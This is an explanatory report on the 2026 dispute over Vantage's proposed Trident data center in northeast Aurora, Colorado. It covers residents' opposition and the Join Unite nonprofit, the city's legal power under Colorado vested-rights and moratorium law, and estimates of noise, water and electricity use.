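# Join Unite and the Fight over Vantage's Trident Data Center in Aurora, Colorado

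## What was the Trident data center, and who organized against it?

Trident was a large data center that Vantage Data Centers planned to build in northeast Aurora, Colorado, on the eastern side of the Denver area. It would have had two buildings full of computers that store and process data, each with its own cooling and backup power. The site was in Windler, a large development area near 48th Avenue and the E-470 toll road, where builders were already selling houses. Nearby residents fought the plan through the fall of 2026, and some formed a nonprofit, Join Unite, to oppose it. In November Vantage gave up the site, and the city council passed a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on accepting, approving or building such projects. By then Microsoft had applied to build another data center near 56th Avenue.

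### The buildings and the land

Anyone who watches a video online or opens a shared file is using a data center. Amy Wiles, who represents Ward II in eastern Aurora on the city council, told a crowd of residents in June 2026 that this had been news to her too. Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* quotes her as saying, "I guess I didn't realize that the 'cloud' isn't like a cloud."

Inside, the computers stand in rows of tall racks. They turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so pumps, fans and chillers run day and night to remove it. If the power fails, batteries take over for the first moments, then generators, usually diesel. A site of Trident's size would normally also need a substation, a fenced yard of transformers that lower the voltage of incoming power to a level the building can use. Most of what a neighbor might see or hear is this supporting equipment.

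Developers want eastern Aurora for its available land and power, according to an Axios report citing CBRE Data Center Solutions, part of the real estate firm CBRE. In Denver7's *Aurora residents to weigh in on future data center development*, Wiles said that her ward has a lot of open land and that she assumed data center developers had noticed it. Power is often harder to find than land, because a utility has to supply a single site with as much electricity as a sizable town uses. Xcel Energy supplies electricity in this part of Aurora, and The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* reports that another data center campus, under construction on 80 acres at the city's eastern edge, should become one of the utility's biggest customers, with a planned capacity of more than 177 megawatts.

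Trident would have joined several data centers already in Aurora, though sources differ on how many. Denver7 cited five, based on an online map, while Marshall Brown, the general manager of Aurora's water utility, referred to nine.

Vantage set out its design in a site plan, the detailed drawing of buildings, roads and equipment that a city must approve before construction. The most specific published description is *Vantage: CO21*, from Baxtel, a commercial directory of data centers, which cites the city's case number, DA-1707-46. It lists two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot at 23001 East 48th Avenue. It also lists 2028 as the planned year, Xcel as the utility, and the plan as still under city review in October 2026. These figures are best treated as approximate because they come from a directory and the plan could still change.

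Spread over two stories, 860,000 square feet of floor space, or nearly 20 acres, would cover about 10 acres of ground, less than a tenth of the lot. The rest would have been available for roads, drainage, electrical equipment and empty space, and how Vantage divided it would have mattered a good deal to the people next door.

Vantage also held land beyond its two-building site plan. Baxtel's *Vantage: CO2 Expansion* lists another 35 acres at East 48th Avenue and E-470, roughly half a mile from the first Trident building. That is about a quarter of the land that Baxtel attributes to Vantage at this corner. Baxtel classes the parcel as "land bank", meaning land that a company has secured for possible later growth, and shows no buildings planned there.

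Baxtel lists neither a power capacity nor a tenant for Trident, and no public source provides either. The missing capacity matters more, because electricity use is a better guide than floor area to how much heat a data center has to shed and how much backup generation it needs.

Comparisons with other projects give a rough estimate of Trident's power demand. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) records a two-story data center near Dallas with 360,750 square feet and 48 megawatts. At the same density, Trident's 860,000 square feet would need about 115 megawatts. The actual figure could easily have been higher, since buildings designed for AI computing tend to use much more power per square foot. Vantage's own Wisconsin campus is to have about 1,000 megawatts across four data centers, an average of 250 megawatts each. Two such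 data centers would need 500 megawatts. The plausible range is therefore from just over 100 megawatts to several hundred, and narrowing it would require a figure from Vantage or Xcel.

Gaps like this one are common in the state. In its policy memo *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, the Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of monitoring, reporting and transparency for a near-complete loss of public trust in data center development. It wants operators to report their electricity and water use.

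### Vantage's business

Vantage, based in Denver, is a wholesale provider, which means it finances and builds data centers, then leases them in very large blocks to tenants that typically bring their own computers. In a press release about its Wisconsin project, Vantage Data Centers (2025) called itself "a leading global provider of hyperscale data center campuses". Hyperscale is the industry's word for the enormous facilities that the biggest cloud and AI companies use.

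Vantage's wholesale tenants can be large technology companies. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, north of Milwaukee, it is building a campus called Lighthouse in partnership with OpenAI and Oracle, according to CommercialSearch's *Vantage's $15B Data Center Project Gets New Partner*. Vantage puts the investment at more than $15 billion and expects to need over 4,000 construction workers at the peak. That doesn't mean the same companies were behind Trident, which was planned as a much smaller project, with two buildings to Lighthouse's four. But the wholesale model helps explain how a project can reach city review with no named user, because the applicant is a landlord that may not have signed a tenant yet or may have agreed to keep the tenant's name private.

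Vantage does not seem to have been short of money. In September 2026 it secured a $2 billion line of credit for early-stage projects in North America, Baxtel reported. The credit initially covers three projects, but Baxtel's summary doesn't name them, so nothing ties it to Aurora. Trident was also not the only Vantage plan to change that fall. In October an investment fund linked to Oman took over plans for a campus near Zaragoza, Spain, in an area where Vantage had announced its own campus a year earlier. A company with this many projects under way has the means to move one of them, but that alone doesn't explain why Vantage moved Trident.

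### The neighborhoods

Windler is a master-planned community, where one developer lays out the houses, streets, parks and shops together before construction starts. *Windler*, a land planner's project page, lists the site as 850 acres along E-470, five minutes from Denver International Airport, and the client as GVP Windler, LLC. The plan includes 16 neighborhoods and 150 acres of parks and open space, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Windler Community is Redefining Aurora*. If Trident's whole lot was within the 850 acres, it would have taken up about an eighth of the community, nearly three-quarters as much land as the parks and open space.

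The sales brochure published under the name Windler offers "future restaurants, shopping, hotels, and businesses" along with new homes and parks. "Businesses" could include a data center, but few buyers would have pictured one of 860,000 square feet. A model-home map from Windler (2025) places the community in Adams County and lists Xcel as its gas and electricity supplier, so the houses and the data center would have had the same electric utility.

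The opposition reached beyond Windler. Sentinel Colorado, Aurora's local newspaper, filed its September coverage of the protests under two more residential areas, Green Valley Ranch and The Reserve. Green Valley Ranch is partly in Denver and partly in Aurora, so some of its residents vote for a different city council from the one that was reviewing Trident.

Neither Baxtel nor the news coverage gives the distance in feet from the data center to the nearest house, and a single number could mislead. A square lot of 108 acres measures nearly 2,200 feet on each side, so a house just across the street from the lot line might be 200 feet from a building or more than 1,000, depending on where on the lot Vantage put it. The generators and cooling equipment might be nearer or farther. Land planned for houses that haven't been built also matters, and a community still under construction has plenty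 of it. The rule that the council took up in December would keep data centers at least 750 feet from residentially zoned land, so the argument came to be about differences of a few hundred feet.

Many residents seem to have learned of Trident late. "We were blindsided by it," Ray Czaplewski said, as quoted in *Aurora neighbors plan to flood City Council Monday* (Harford, 2026), published on September 28, the day of the council meeting. One speaker at the meeting hoped that council members, once retired, would not find themselves "betrayed by developers and government officials", according to *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents* (Harford, 2026). An Axios report on Wiles's listening session in June, attended by about 80 residents and officials, gives some support to the claim of surprise. It describes a debate about data centers in general and Wiles's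 visit to a campus run by another company, QTS, but doesn't mention Trident. This evidence is weak because a short news item leaves out most of what people say at a meeting, and it doesn't show when Vantage filed its plan or whom the city notified.

### Join Unite

Little is public about Join Unite, and most of it comes from one article, The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). The article describes the group as a nonprofit that residents formed to oppose Trident. It quotes two members, Tara Miller and Dan Bergander, on their relief when Vantage decided to move. "It took the stress off us," Bergander said.

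No public source shows when the group formed or registered, who its officers are, how many members it has, or how much money it has raised and from whom. The word "nonprofit" could refer to a corporation formed by filing papers with the Colorado secretary of state, or to an association of people who have filed nothing. It could also mean that the group is exempt from federal income tax, which the Internal Revenue Service decides separately.

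Join Unite existed by November 29, when the article appeared. Residents were already organizing by September 28, when they planned to fill the council chamber, but it isn't clear whether the group arranged that turnout, grew out of it, or had nothing to do with it.

Join Unite's first aim was to stop Trident. After Vantage decided to leave, members turned to Microsoft's application. They want the city to open up its review, and Bergander asked for a plain-language summary of what Microsoft plans to build, including any later phases. Miller also called for the state to regulate data centers because she thinks deciding "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" does not work. Two members voiced these broader aims in interviews, but it is unknown whether the group as a whole has adopted them.

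Many people opposed Trident without any known tie to Join Unite, including Czaplewski and Gary Zimmerman, who is probably the project's most quoted opponent. The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026) calls Zimmerman simply a resident. Either man may belong to the group, but no published account says so. This makes credit hard to assign, because there is good evidence that neighbors pressured the council and the company for months, but very little about how much of that pressure came from Join Unite.

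The critics also differed in what they wanted. Zimmerman says he uses AI himself and objects to data centers only when they are near homes and hospitals. Paige Dayton, a 20-year-old who came to the June session, had a broader complaint. She said that people her age were struggling to find work because of AI, and that AI could not expand without data centers. Moving Trident a few miles would address Zimmerman's objection but not hers. As far as the coverage shows, the Trident campaign was mostly about the data center's location.

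### The dispute in outline

All dates are in 2026.

- June 29 to August 10: Wiles holds her listening session. Six weeks later the council rejects an emergency ban that she proposed, by 6 votes to 5, as The Center Square reported.
- September 28: Neighbors take their protest against Trident to the city council.
- October 5: Mayor Mike Coffman seeks to halt the project "regardless of the litigation risk" to the city, in the words quoted by Harford (2026), in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*.
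- October 22 to 26: Vantage is looking for another site and wants the city to hold off on new rules, according to Harford (2026), in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*. Days later the council votes down a moratorium, and Zimmerman tells its members "you all failed us", as Harford (2026), in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*, reported.
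- November 18 to 23: "No decision has been made to relocate the project," Mark Freeman says in Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). Five days later the council passes a temporary moratorium covering most of the city, and the city learns the same night that Vantage has withdrawn from the 48th Avenue site.
- December 1 to 7: Microsoft is going ahead with its own project, Harford (2026), in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*, reports. The 750-foot rule goes before the council on December 7.

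## What power did the city have to stop the project?

Aurora had broad power over where future data centers could go, but much less over one already in review. It could reject Trident if the site plan broke an existing rule. But Colorado law generally requires a city to judge an application by the rules in force when the developer submits it, so a ban passed in October or November might not have applied to Vantage's plan. The city's power over Trident depends mostly on the zoning of the land and on how broadly a court would interpret an exception for public health and safety.

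### From zoning to building permit

Aurora is a home-rule city, so it governs itself under its own charter and has wide authority over local matters. *General Provisions*, the first chapter of the city's development code, reserves for Aurora every power over land use that Colorado law gives home-rule cities.

In practice the work falls to the planning director, who is a city employee, to a planning commission of seven unpaid residents whom the council appoints, and to the elected council itself. The City of Aurora's *Zoning and Subdivision Procedures*, which include amendments from April 2025, divide the decisions this way:

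| Stage | What it settles | Who decides | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Which uses the land may have | Council, after the commission's recommendation | Yes, before both |
| Master plan | Streets, open space and land uses across a large area | Planning commission | Yes |
| Subdivision plat | Lot lines | Planning director | No |
| Conditional use, where the zoning requires it | Whether this use suits this location | Planning commission | Yes |
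| Site plan | Buildings, roads and equipment | Planning director, or the commission if the plan needs major exceptions | Only before the commission |
| Building permit | Whether the construction meets building codes | City building staff | No |

The council has the most freedom at the first stage. Sentinel Colorado reported that in August 2026 Aurora allowed data centers in industrial zones, airport districts and mixed-use office-industrial zones. In certain other mixed-use zones they were a conditional use, which requires a public hearing and a specific approval.

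Land developed in phases also needs a master plan, and the city can't approve a site plan that conflicts with it. The hearing on the master plan comes early, often before there are any residents to attend it.

If the zoning already permits a project, the developer faces a fairly narrow test. The planning director checks whether the site plan complies with the code, other city regulations, the master plan and any earlier conditions on the land. The director may attach conditions, but only to bring the plan into compliance. If a project is unusually complex or could seriously affect its surroundings, the director may send it to the commission, which holds a hearing but has to apply the same criteria. Even if neighbors testified that a building was too big for the area, the commission would still need to find a rule that it broke in order to reject it.

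Something similar happened in Colorado Springs in the summer of 2026. Planning staff there concluded that the zoning already permitted Project Taurus, a data center in a former Intel chip plant, and approved it themselves. Opponents appealed, but the planning commission rejected the appeal 6 to 2 after hours of testimony, according to the Colorado Times Recorder (2026).

A conditional use gives the city much broader grounds to refuse a project. Aurora's commission may approve one only if its size, scale and operating hours suit the surrounding area, both as it exists and as the city has planned it. The project must not change the area's predominant character, and the developer must reduce any harm to the surroundings as far as practicable. A commission could plausibly decide that 860,000 square feet of data center would change the character of a new residential community.

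Under the code, the commission decides on conditional uses, and the council takes over only on appeal or if its members vote to review the case. Sentinel Colorado, however, described the council as having the final decision.

### Trident's probable route

Baxtel's listing doesn't give the zoning of the Trident lot, and the August account of the city's rules doesn't mention the project. The evidence weakly suggests that the project was a permitted use that the planning director could approve.

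Baxtel describes the city's case as a site plan and mentions no conditional use. This is only weak evidence that Trident didn't need conditional use approval, because Aurora wants a single application covering every approval a project needs, so the same case could have included a conditional use request. The mayor's position is better evidence. If Trident had needed that approval, the city could have waited for the hearing and refused on the ordinary ground of neighborhood character. Instead, Mayor Coffman talked about halting the project despite the risk of a lawsuit, and the council argued over moratoriums. Still, politicians don't always choose the legally easiest option, and a mayor facing angry residents may not want to wait for a hearing.

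Even when the zoning permits a use, a site plan goes to the commission if it needs major adjustments, meaning large exceptions to the city's standards. The commission must then consider whether the buildings are compatible with their surroundings in size and scale, and whether the developer has reduced any harm to those surroundings. If Vantage had requested such an exception, the neighbors would have had a hearing and better grounds for objecting.

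The neighbors might have had such a hearing automatically a few years earlier if Windler is in Subarea A or B. The April 2024 version of the City of Aurora's *Development Applications* sent most large site plans in those subareas to the commission, which applied the broader test. One exception covered industrial projects at least 300 feet from a residential zone. In Subarea C, staff already decided site plans unless the developer wanted major adjustments. The newer text extends staff approval to the whole city, so the change made no difference to Trident if Windler is in Subarea C.

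### Notice, hearings and appeals

Even when staff decide on an application, the city has to notify some of the neighbors. Within 10 days of receiving the application, it must mail notice to the owners of abutting property and to registered neighborhood groups within a mile. It must write to them again at least 10 days before the planning director approves the plan.

A household a few hundred feet away that doesn't belong to a registered group has no right to a letter. The 108-acre lot is in a community still under construction, so it may mostly border roads and land the developer hasn't sold, and new residents may not have registered a group. The city could therefore have followed its notice rules while many people nearby heard nothing, which would fit the residents' complaint that Trident blindsided them.

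For some types of application, the code also requires a neighborhood meeting if a registered group asks for one, if the city has received significant comments, or if the director sees potential for controversy. The developer must present the proposed use, height and layout at the meeting. It must then give the city a written summary of the neighbors' concerns and any changes it will make in response. If Trident's application was one of these types, the September protests were reason enough for a meeting.

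Residents had no general right to a public hearing on a site plan that the director could approve. The one exception is when a developer wants a vested right. The developer must ask for it when applying, and the director can grant it only after a public hearing, with notice in a newspaper at least 10 days ahead.

The right to appeal to the council is also narrow. Only the applicant or the owner of an adjacent property may appeal, and they must do so within 10 days of the decision and identify the rule that the city misapplied. Most of the people who filled the council chamber in September probably wouldn't have been eligible to appeal.

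Any council member can move to "call up" a decision before it takes effect. If the motion passes, the council can approve the project, change it or reverse the decision. This was the council's most direct power over Trident, but the council would have had to apply the criteria already in the code. It also needed a decision to review, and in October, when the pressure on members was greatest, staff were still reviewing the site plan.

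### How state law protects a developer

Colorado's statute on vested property rights, article 68 of title 24, gives developers one protection that starts when they apply and another that starts when the city approves the plan.

The earlier one mattered more for Trident. Section 24-68-102.5 requires a local government to judge an application for a "site specific development plan" only by the laws and regulations in effect when the developer submitted it. Such a plan describes with reasonable certainty the type and intensity of use on a particular piece of land. Under Aurora's code, both site plans and final plats qualify.

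Under the statute, a filing counts as an application only if it is substantially complete and meets the local government's submission requirements. If a city reviews a plan in several stages, it must use the date of the original first-stage application. A developer's protection could therefore start months earlier if a previous filing for the same land began the process that leads to final approval.

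Aurora's own test of completeness is a little stricter. An application must include the fee and all the required information, in enough detail to evaluate. The planning director decides what information each kind of application needs and has 10 days to tell the applicant what is missing. This gives staff some control over when an application counts as complete. But state law requires only substantial completeness, so a court would probably be unsympathetic if the city kept finding small gaps until the council had time to change the rules.

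The statute has an exception that lets a local government apply a new law to pending applications if the law is "necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety." The word "immediate" makes the exception hard for a city to use, because it suggests a danger that can't wait for the usual process.

The second protection is the vested right itself, which lets the owner build an approved plan under its approved terms for a set period, normally three years under state law and five under Aurora's code. During that time the city can block the project only if the owner consents, the city pays compensation, or there is a serious hazard that nobody could reasonably have discovered before the approval. The city never approved Trident's plan. Without an approved plan, a developer gets a vested right under Aurora's code only after taking substantial steps in reliance on a building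 permit, and a project still in site plan review wouldn't normally have a permit.

Even a vested project has to obey general rules that apply to all property, such as building and fire codes. Aurora held data centers to the same noise limits as other businesses, so a stricter limit for every business might well have applied to Trident even after approval. A limit only for data centers would be harder to call a general rule. Home-rule status probably doesn't exempt Aurora from the statute, which covers home-rule cities and declares vested property rights a matter of statewide concern.

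The council seems to have understood this in August, when it voted to write rules on cooling and setbacks that would apply only to future projects. The city had said in June that five data centers were already in the development process. Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations* reported that city manager Jason Batchelor expected a final vote in late September or early October. By late October Vantage was asking the city to hold off on the rules, so its application almost certainly came before them.

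### What a moratorium can do

Colorado governments may pause development while they write new rules. The leading case is *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of Pitkin County*, which the Colorado Supreme Court decided in 2007. Pitkin County, which includes Aspen, had put a ten-month moratorium on land use applications in one area while it worked on a new plan. Landowners there argued that the county lacked the authority. The court held that the county had it under the Local Government Land Use Control Enabling Act, a broadly worded state law that covers cities as well as counties.

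This puts Aurora in a stronger position than local governments in some other states. Hill County, Texas, repealed a data center moratorium in June 2026 after opponents sued in federal court, and replaced it with a new approval process. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the repeal appears to support the claim that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects.

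A landowner may also argue that a moratorium "takes" property, which would require compensation under the US Constitution. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered two moratoriums that had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking. Judges instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The majority added that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

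The moratorium that Aurora eventually passed looks fairly safe under these two cases. It runs from late November 2026 through September 2027, according to Harford (2026), in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*. That is about ten months, roughly the length the court upheld in *Droste*. Axios reported similar moratoriums nearby, of ten months in Jefferson County and a year in Denver. The "indefinite moratorium" that Coffman called for in October, as quoted by Harford, would have been harder to defend, because both cases involved temporary measures.

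Pausing new applications is different from stopping work on one the city already has. *Droste* supports the general power to impose a moratorium, but it doesn't give a city an easy way around the rule on pending applications. Aurora could argue that a pause only delays the review and leaves the old criteria in place. Vantage would reply that the statute exists to prevent a city from holding up a project for a long time while it writes new rules for it. Even if the city were right, it would have to apply the old criteria when the pause ended, so the neighbors might gain only a ten-month delay.

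### The same project, filed two months apart

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center in an industrial zone, 600 feet from residentially zoned land. On March 1, a new rule takes effect, modeled on the proposal The Denver Focal described in December. The rule bans data centers within 750 feet of residentially zoned land and makes them a conditional use between 750 feet and half a mile away.

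| Step | Developer files February 1 | Developer files April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply | The old ones, under which the use is permitted | The new ones, under which the site is too close |
| Completeness check | A substantially complete filing keeps its February date | A complete filing makes no difference |
| Site plan | The director approves it if it meets the old standards | The director has to reject it |
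| Council review | Members may call it up, but apply the old standards | Members would have to change the rule to allow it |
| Vested right | Five years from approval, if the developer asked for it | None |
| Building permit | Available, under current building and fire codes | Not available |

The buildings are identical, and the only thing that separates them is the filing date.

Small changes to the facts could change the result. If the February filing lacked major studies and the developer supplied them only in mid-March, the city could argue that there was no application until then. If the site were 1,500 feet from the residential zone, the April version could still go ahead, but only as a conditional use, which requires a hearing and the broader test. A moratorium starting on March 1 would keep the city from accepting the April application. If the council could show an immediate danger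 to health or safety, it could apply the new rule to both the February and April applications.

Because writing careful rules takes months of public hearings, the arrangement also gives developers who read the agenda a good reason to file early. Microsoft's application raises this problem, since The Denver Focal reported that its review cycle began hours before the November vote.

### How serious was the litigation risk?

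In early October, Coffman wanted to stop Trident even if the developer sued. The risk he was accepting depends on how the city tried to stop the project.

The city's safest option was to reject the site plan under existing rules. Vantage could have challenged that decision in state court under Rule 106 of the Colorado Rules of Civil Procedure, which gives an applicant 28 days to sue. The judge would mostly have considered whether the decision-makers applied the right standard and had some evidence for their conclusion. For example, if staff had found that the generators would break the noise limits or that a data center conflicted with the Windler master plan, Aurora would have had a good chance of winning. But the city needed an actual violation, and there is no sign of one in the mayor's quoted remarks or the reported council debates.

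Vantage could also have quoted the mayor against the city. When a council rules on a single application, it acts somewhat like a court, and the applicant is entitled to a fair hearing. On October 22, Coffman was demanding rules to ensure "that we never have another Trident situation again", according to Harford. A developer's lawyer would present this as proof that the city had prejudged the application. The city could answer that Coffman was talking about future policy and that the mayor doesn't ordinarily decide the outcome, although he did break a tie in August.

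Applying a new ban or a moratorium to Trident would have been much riskier. Vantage's argument is that it applied under the old rules and that, under state law, those rules govern. Aurora could have replied that the application wasn't substantially complete, which would depend on documents in the city's file. It could also have invoked the health and safety exception, but its own record would have weakened that claim. In August the council had rejected a pause and exempted projects already in the pipeline, and nine data centers were operating in the city. Aurora would have struggled to explain in October why the danger had become immediate, unless it had learned something new about Trident's emissions or noise.

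The council could also have tried to rezone the lot. Its code allows it to start a zoning change itself, and zoning alone creates no vested right. But rezoning an individual parcel requires either an error in the map or changed conditions, as well as hearings before the commission and the council. Even if the rezoning had passed, state law would still have protected the pending application.

The city's financial exposure was probably smaller than the phrase "litigation risk" suggests. Vantage had no approved plan, so it could not claim the compensation that the statute provides for vested rights. A takings claim would have been difficult too, because the land could still hold other kinds of buildings and the delay would have been temporary. A lawsuit would more likely have cost the city a year or more of legal fees and ended with an order to review the plan under the old rules, and the data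 center could still have been built.

Vantage withdrew from the site before any of this led to a reported court ruling. It is therefore uncertain how a Colorado judge would treat a data center moratorium applied to a pending site plan, though the developer would have had the stronger argument based on the statute's text.

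## How well founded were the neighbors' concerns, and what did supporters expect to gain?

Noise was probably the neighbors' best-founded concern, and the fear that Trident would drain Aurora's water supply was the weakest. The worry about electricity bills was more reasonable than Xcel made it sound. There is too little evidence on exhaust and home values to say much about either. Supporters could point to a lot of construction work and some tax revenue, but few permanent jobs.

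These judgments rest mainly on evidence from other data centers. Besides the power capacity, Baxtel's description of Trident omits the cooling design and the number of generators, which may be recorded only in the city's case file. In mid-October, the editorial board of the local newspaper, Sentinel Colorado, wrote in *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026) that the city needed "vetted, site-specific evidence to distinguish genuine hazards from speculation". For a project like Trident, that evidence would include a list of the outdoor equipment and a forecast of the noise at the nearest homes.

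### Noise

Residents were already raising concerns about noise with the council in August, Denver7 reported, and Council Member Gianina Horton wanted to look into it even if that proved costly. The city said its general noise limits, which vary by zoning and time of day, already apply. City Manager Jason Batchelor said staff would evaluate the noise if someone complained, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora considers targeted regulations for new data centers amidst growing concerns*. Residents can make such a complaint only once the machines are running, when moving them is expensive.

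Batchelor's answer, as reported, included no decibel figures. Colorado's noise statute sets the upper limit, because cities may set their own limits only if they are at least as strict. In residential zones, the state maximum is 55 decibels by day and 50 from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., measured at least 25 feet beyond the property line. In light industrial zones, the limits are 70 by day and 65 at night.

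A simple formula for how sound from a single small source fades over open ground is L2 = L1 − 20 log10(r2/r1), where L1 is the level at distance r1 and L2 is the level at distance r2. Suppose a cooling unit produces 75 decibels at 50 feet, a figure assumed for illustration and not measured from anything Vantage planned to install. A house 800 feet away is 16 times as far, and the logarithm of 16 is about 1.2, so the level there would be about 24 decibels lower, or 51 decibels.

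A large data center has many such machines. Ten equally loud machines running together produce ten times the sound energy of one, which adds 10 decibels and sounds about twice as loud to most people.

| Distance | One machine | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 feet | 75 decibels | 85 decibels |
| 200 feet | 63 | 73 |
| 800 feet | 51 | 61 |
| Half a mile | 41 | 51 |

On these assumptions, one machine at 800 feet comes close to the state's nighttime limit for a residential zone, and ten exceed it by a wide margin. Doubling the distance reduces the noise by 6 decibels, so a 1,500-foot setback would be only modestly quieter than a 750-foot one.

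The table's estimates could be too high or too low by 10 decibels or more, because the formula leaves out several things that affect noise. A solid wall or the data center building itself can block much of the sound if it stands between the machines and the house. A developer can also buy quieter fans and put them on the far side of the lot. But on clear, still nights, a layer of warm air often bends sound back toward the ground, which can make it louder at the house.

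The formula also doesn't capture low-frequency hum, which passes through walls more easily. Colorado measures noise in dB(A), a scale that gives low frequencies little weight because human ears are less sensitive to them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this under-reports data center noise by more than 10 decibels. A steady 70-decibel hum at 63 hertz, a deep bass note, would register at about 44 dB(A) and pass the nighttime limit. It would register at about 69 on the dB(C) scale, which keeps most of the bass. That would exceed the limit of 65 dB(C) at the property line that Weld County, north of Denver, has added. The federation says it is unclear whether 65 is the right number and wants the state to investigate.

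Evidence from existing data centers suggests the concern about noise is realistic. In Utah, a television reporter measured 70 decibels about a block from a 55-acre campus run by Aligned, another data center company, according to KSL's *Some data center companies are working to be 'good neighbors'*. One neighbor compared the sound to ten lawn mowers. Aligned attributed it to the exhausts of backup generators, which it said run mostly during brief tests and emergencies. A single reading can't show how long the noise lasted, but 70 decibels is 20 decibels above Colorado's nighttime limit for homes.

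Vantage has had noise complaints of its own. People half a mile from its data center in Sterling, Virginia, can hear the whine of the gas turbines, sometimes mixed with the rumble of diesel generators, according to E&E News' *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge*. Sterling is a poor guide to how Trident will sound, though, because its turbines generate power on site, whereas Baxtel lists Xcel as Trident's utility and mentions no turbines.

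### Water

Colorado was in a severe drought in 2026, and residents repeatedly asked why the city would add a large water user. Arvin Martinez said a new data center would be "taking what little water we have", as quoted in Denver7's *Aurora city council rejects six month data center ban*. Talk of closed-loop cooling didn't reassure Jeffrey McFarland, who said that "a closed system doesn't mean no water" and that such systems can leak.

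Aurora Water replied that the city's nine data centers together account for 0.3% of annual demand and that the average one uses about 500,000 gallons a month. That is about as much as 333 people use indoors in a month, at the utility's estimate of 1,500 gallons each, or as much as an average golf course uses in half a day, at 1 million gallons a day. Most of the data centers' water goes to landscaping, according to Marshall Brown of Aurora Water.

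The two main figures are consistent. Nine data centers each using 500,000 gallons a month would use 54 million gallons a year. If that is 0.3% of demand, the city uses about 18 billion gallons a year, or roughly 125 gallons per resident per day, which is plausible for a dry city with a lot of lawns.

An average of existing data centers is a poor guide to a new one, because water use depends heavily on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water into vapor, and the operator has to replace the water that evaporates. Closed-loop cooling pumps the same liquid around a circuit, picking up heat from the computers and releasing it outdoors. The Center Square reported that evaporative systems use between 300,000 and 5 million gallons a day. The two QTS data centers in Aurora hold 300,000 gallons in their closed-loop cooling systems and reuse it.

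The Federation of American Scientists assumes that data centers typically use 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, or almost 4.2 million gallons a year for each megawatt running constantly. At that rate, Trident would use about 480 million gallons a year if it needed 115 megawatts, the low end of the range estimated from its floor area. That is nearly nine times as much as all nine existing data centers combined and about 2.7% of the city's demand. With closed-loop cooling, Trident's water use could be close to zero, apart from bathrooms and landscaping.

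Trident probably couldn't have used evaporative cooling, the system that needs more water. In June, Brown said the city's standards effectively prohibited data centers that rely heavily on it, according to Axios. The council later banned it in future projects, as reported in Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). Even if that ban came too late to cover Trident, the older standards applied.

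McFarland was right that closed loops can leak, but the volumes are small. If both QTS systems lost all their liquid at once, the city would lose less water than a golf course uses in eight hours. Any additives in the liquid would be a more serious concern than the amount.

Cooling systems that save water can be noisier, and the neighbors might have noticed the noise more than the water savings. Michael Grassmick, a vice president at QTS, told residents that a data center that uses less water needs more electricity. Closed-loop systems usually rely on more fans and compressors, and much of that equipment is outdoors. If a council bans evaporative cooling without tightening its noise rules, it may protect the reservoirs but expose nearby residents to more noise.

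### How much electricity?

The 177-megawatt campus under construction elsewhere in Aurora is a useful comparison for Trident. It belongs to QTS, The Colorado Sun reported in October 2023. A megawatt measures the rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour is the electricity used at a rate of one megawatt for an hour. If the campus drew 177 megawatts constantly for a year, or 8,760 hours, it would use about 1.55 million megawatt-hours. The table applies the same arithmetic to the rough range for Trident and uses the Federation of American Scientists' figure of 8,302 kilowatt-hours a year for an average Colorado household.

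| Data center | Constant demand | Yearly use | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTS campus | 177 megawatts | 1.55 million megawatt-hours | 187,000 |
| Trident, low estimate | 115 megawatts | 1.01 million | 121,000 |
| Trident, high estimate | 500 megawatts | 4.38 million | 528,000 |

These are upper limits for each capacity, since no data center runs at full power all year. QTS expected to peak at 160 megawatts and to take ten years to reach full capacity.

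Even the low estimate is large for a single customer. In 2023 Xcel forecast that it would sell 40.3 million megawatt-hours across Colorado in 2030. A constant load of 115 megawatts would use 2.5% of that, and a load at the high estimate would use almost 11%. Xcel told residents that the biggest single demand in the state was a steel mill in Pueblo, at up to 240 megawatts, so Trident could have used between half and twice as much power as the mill.

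### Do data centers raise electricity rates?

Martinez also worried about electricity bills for people who already have trouble paying them. Aurora has no authority over the energy effects of a data center, so Xcel had to address this concern. "Data centers do not raise your (electricity) rates," Nathan Steele of Xcel said when Arapahoe County leaders toured data centers in late September, as quoted by Harford (2026) in *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*. "Data centers pay their own way." At Wiles's town hall, another Xcel representative, Hollie Velasquez Horvath, said that data centers pay for their own distribution equipment and any transmission lines they need.

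Households can also pay for data centers indirectly. A utility builds power plants and major lines years ahead of demand, then recovers the money, plus a return, from its customers. If a data center never opens, leaves early or pays less than its share, the utility's other customers pay more. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster* (2026), meant mostly to reassure people about data centers, concedes this. Kansas law bars direct subsidies for a data center's electricity, but utilities can still ask regulators for rate increases to pay for lines and substations that serve growing demand.

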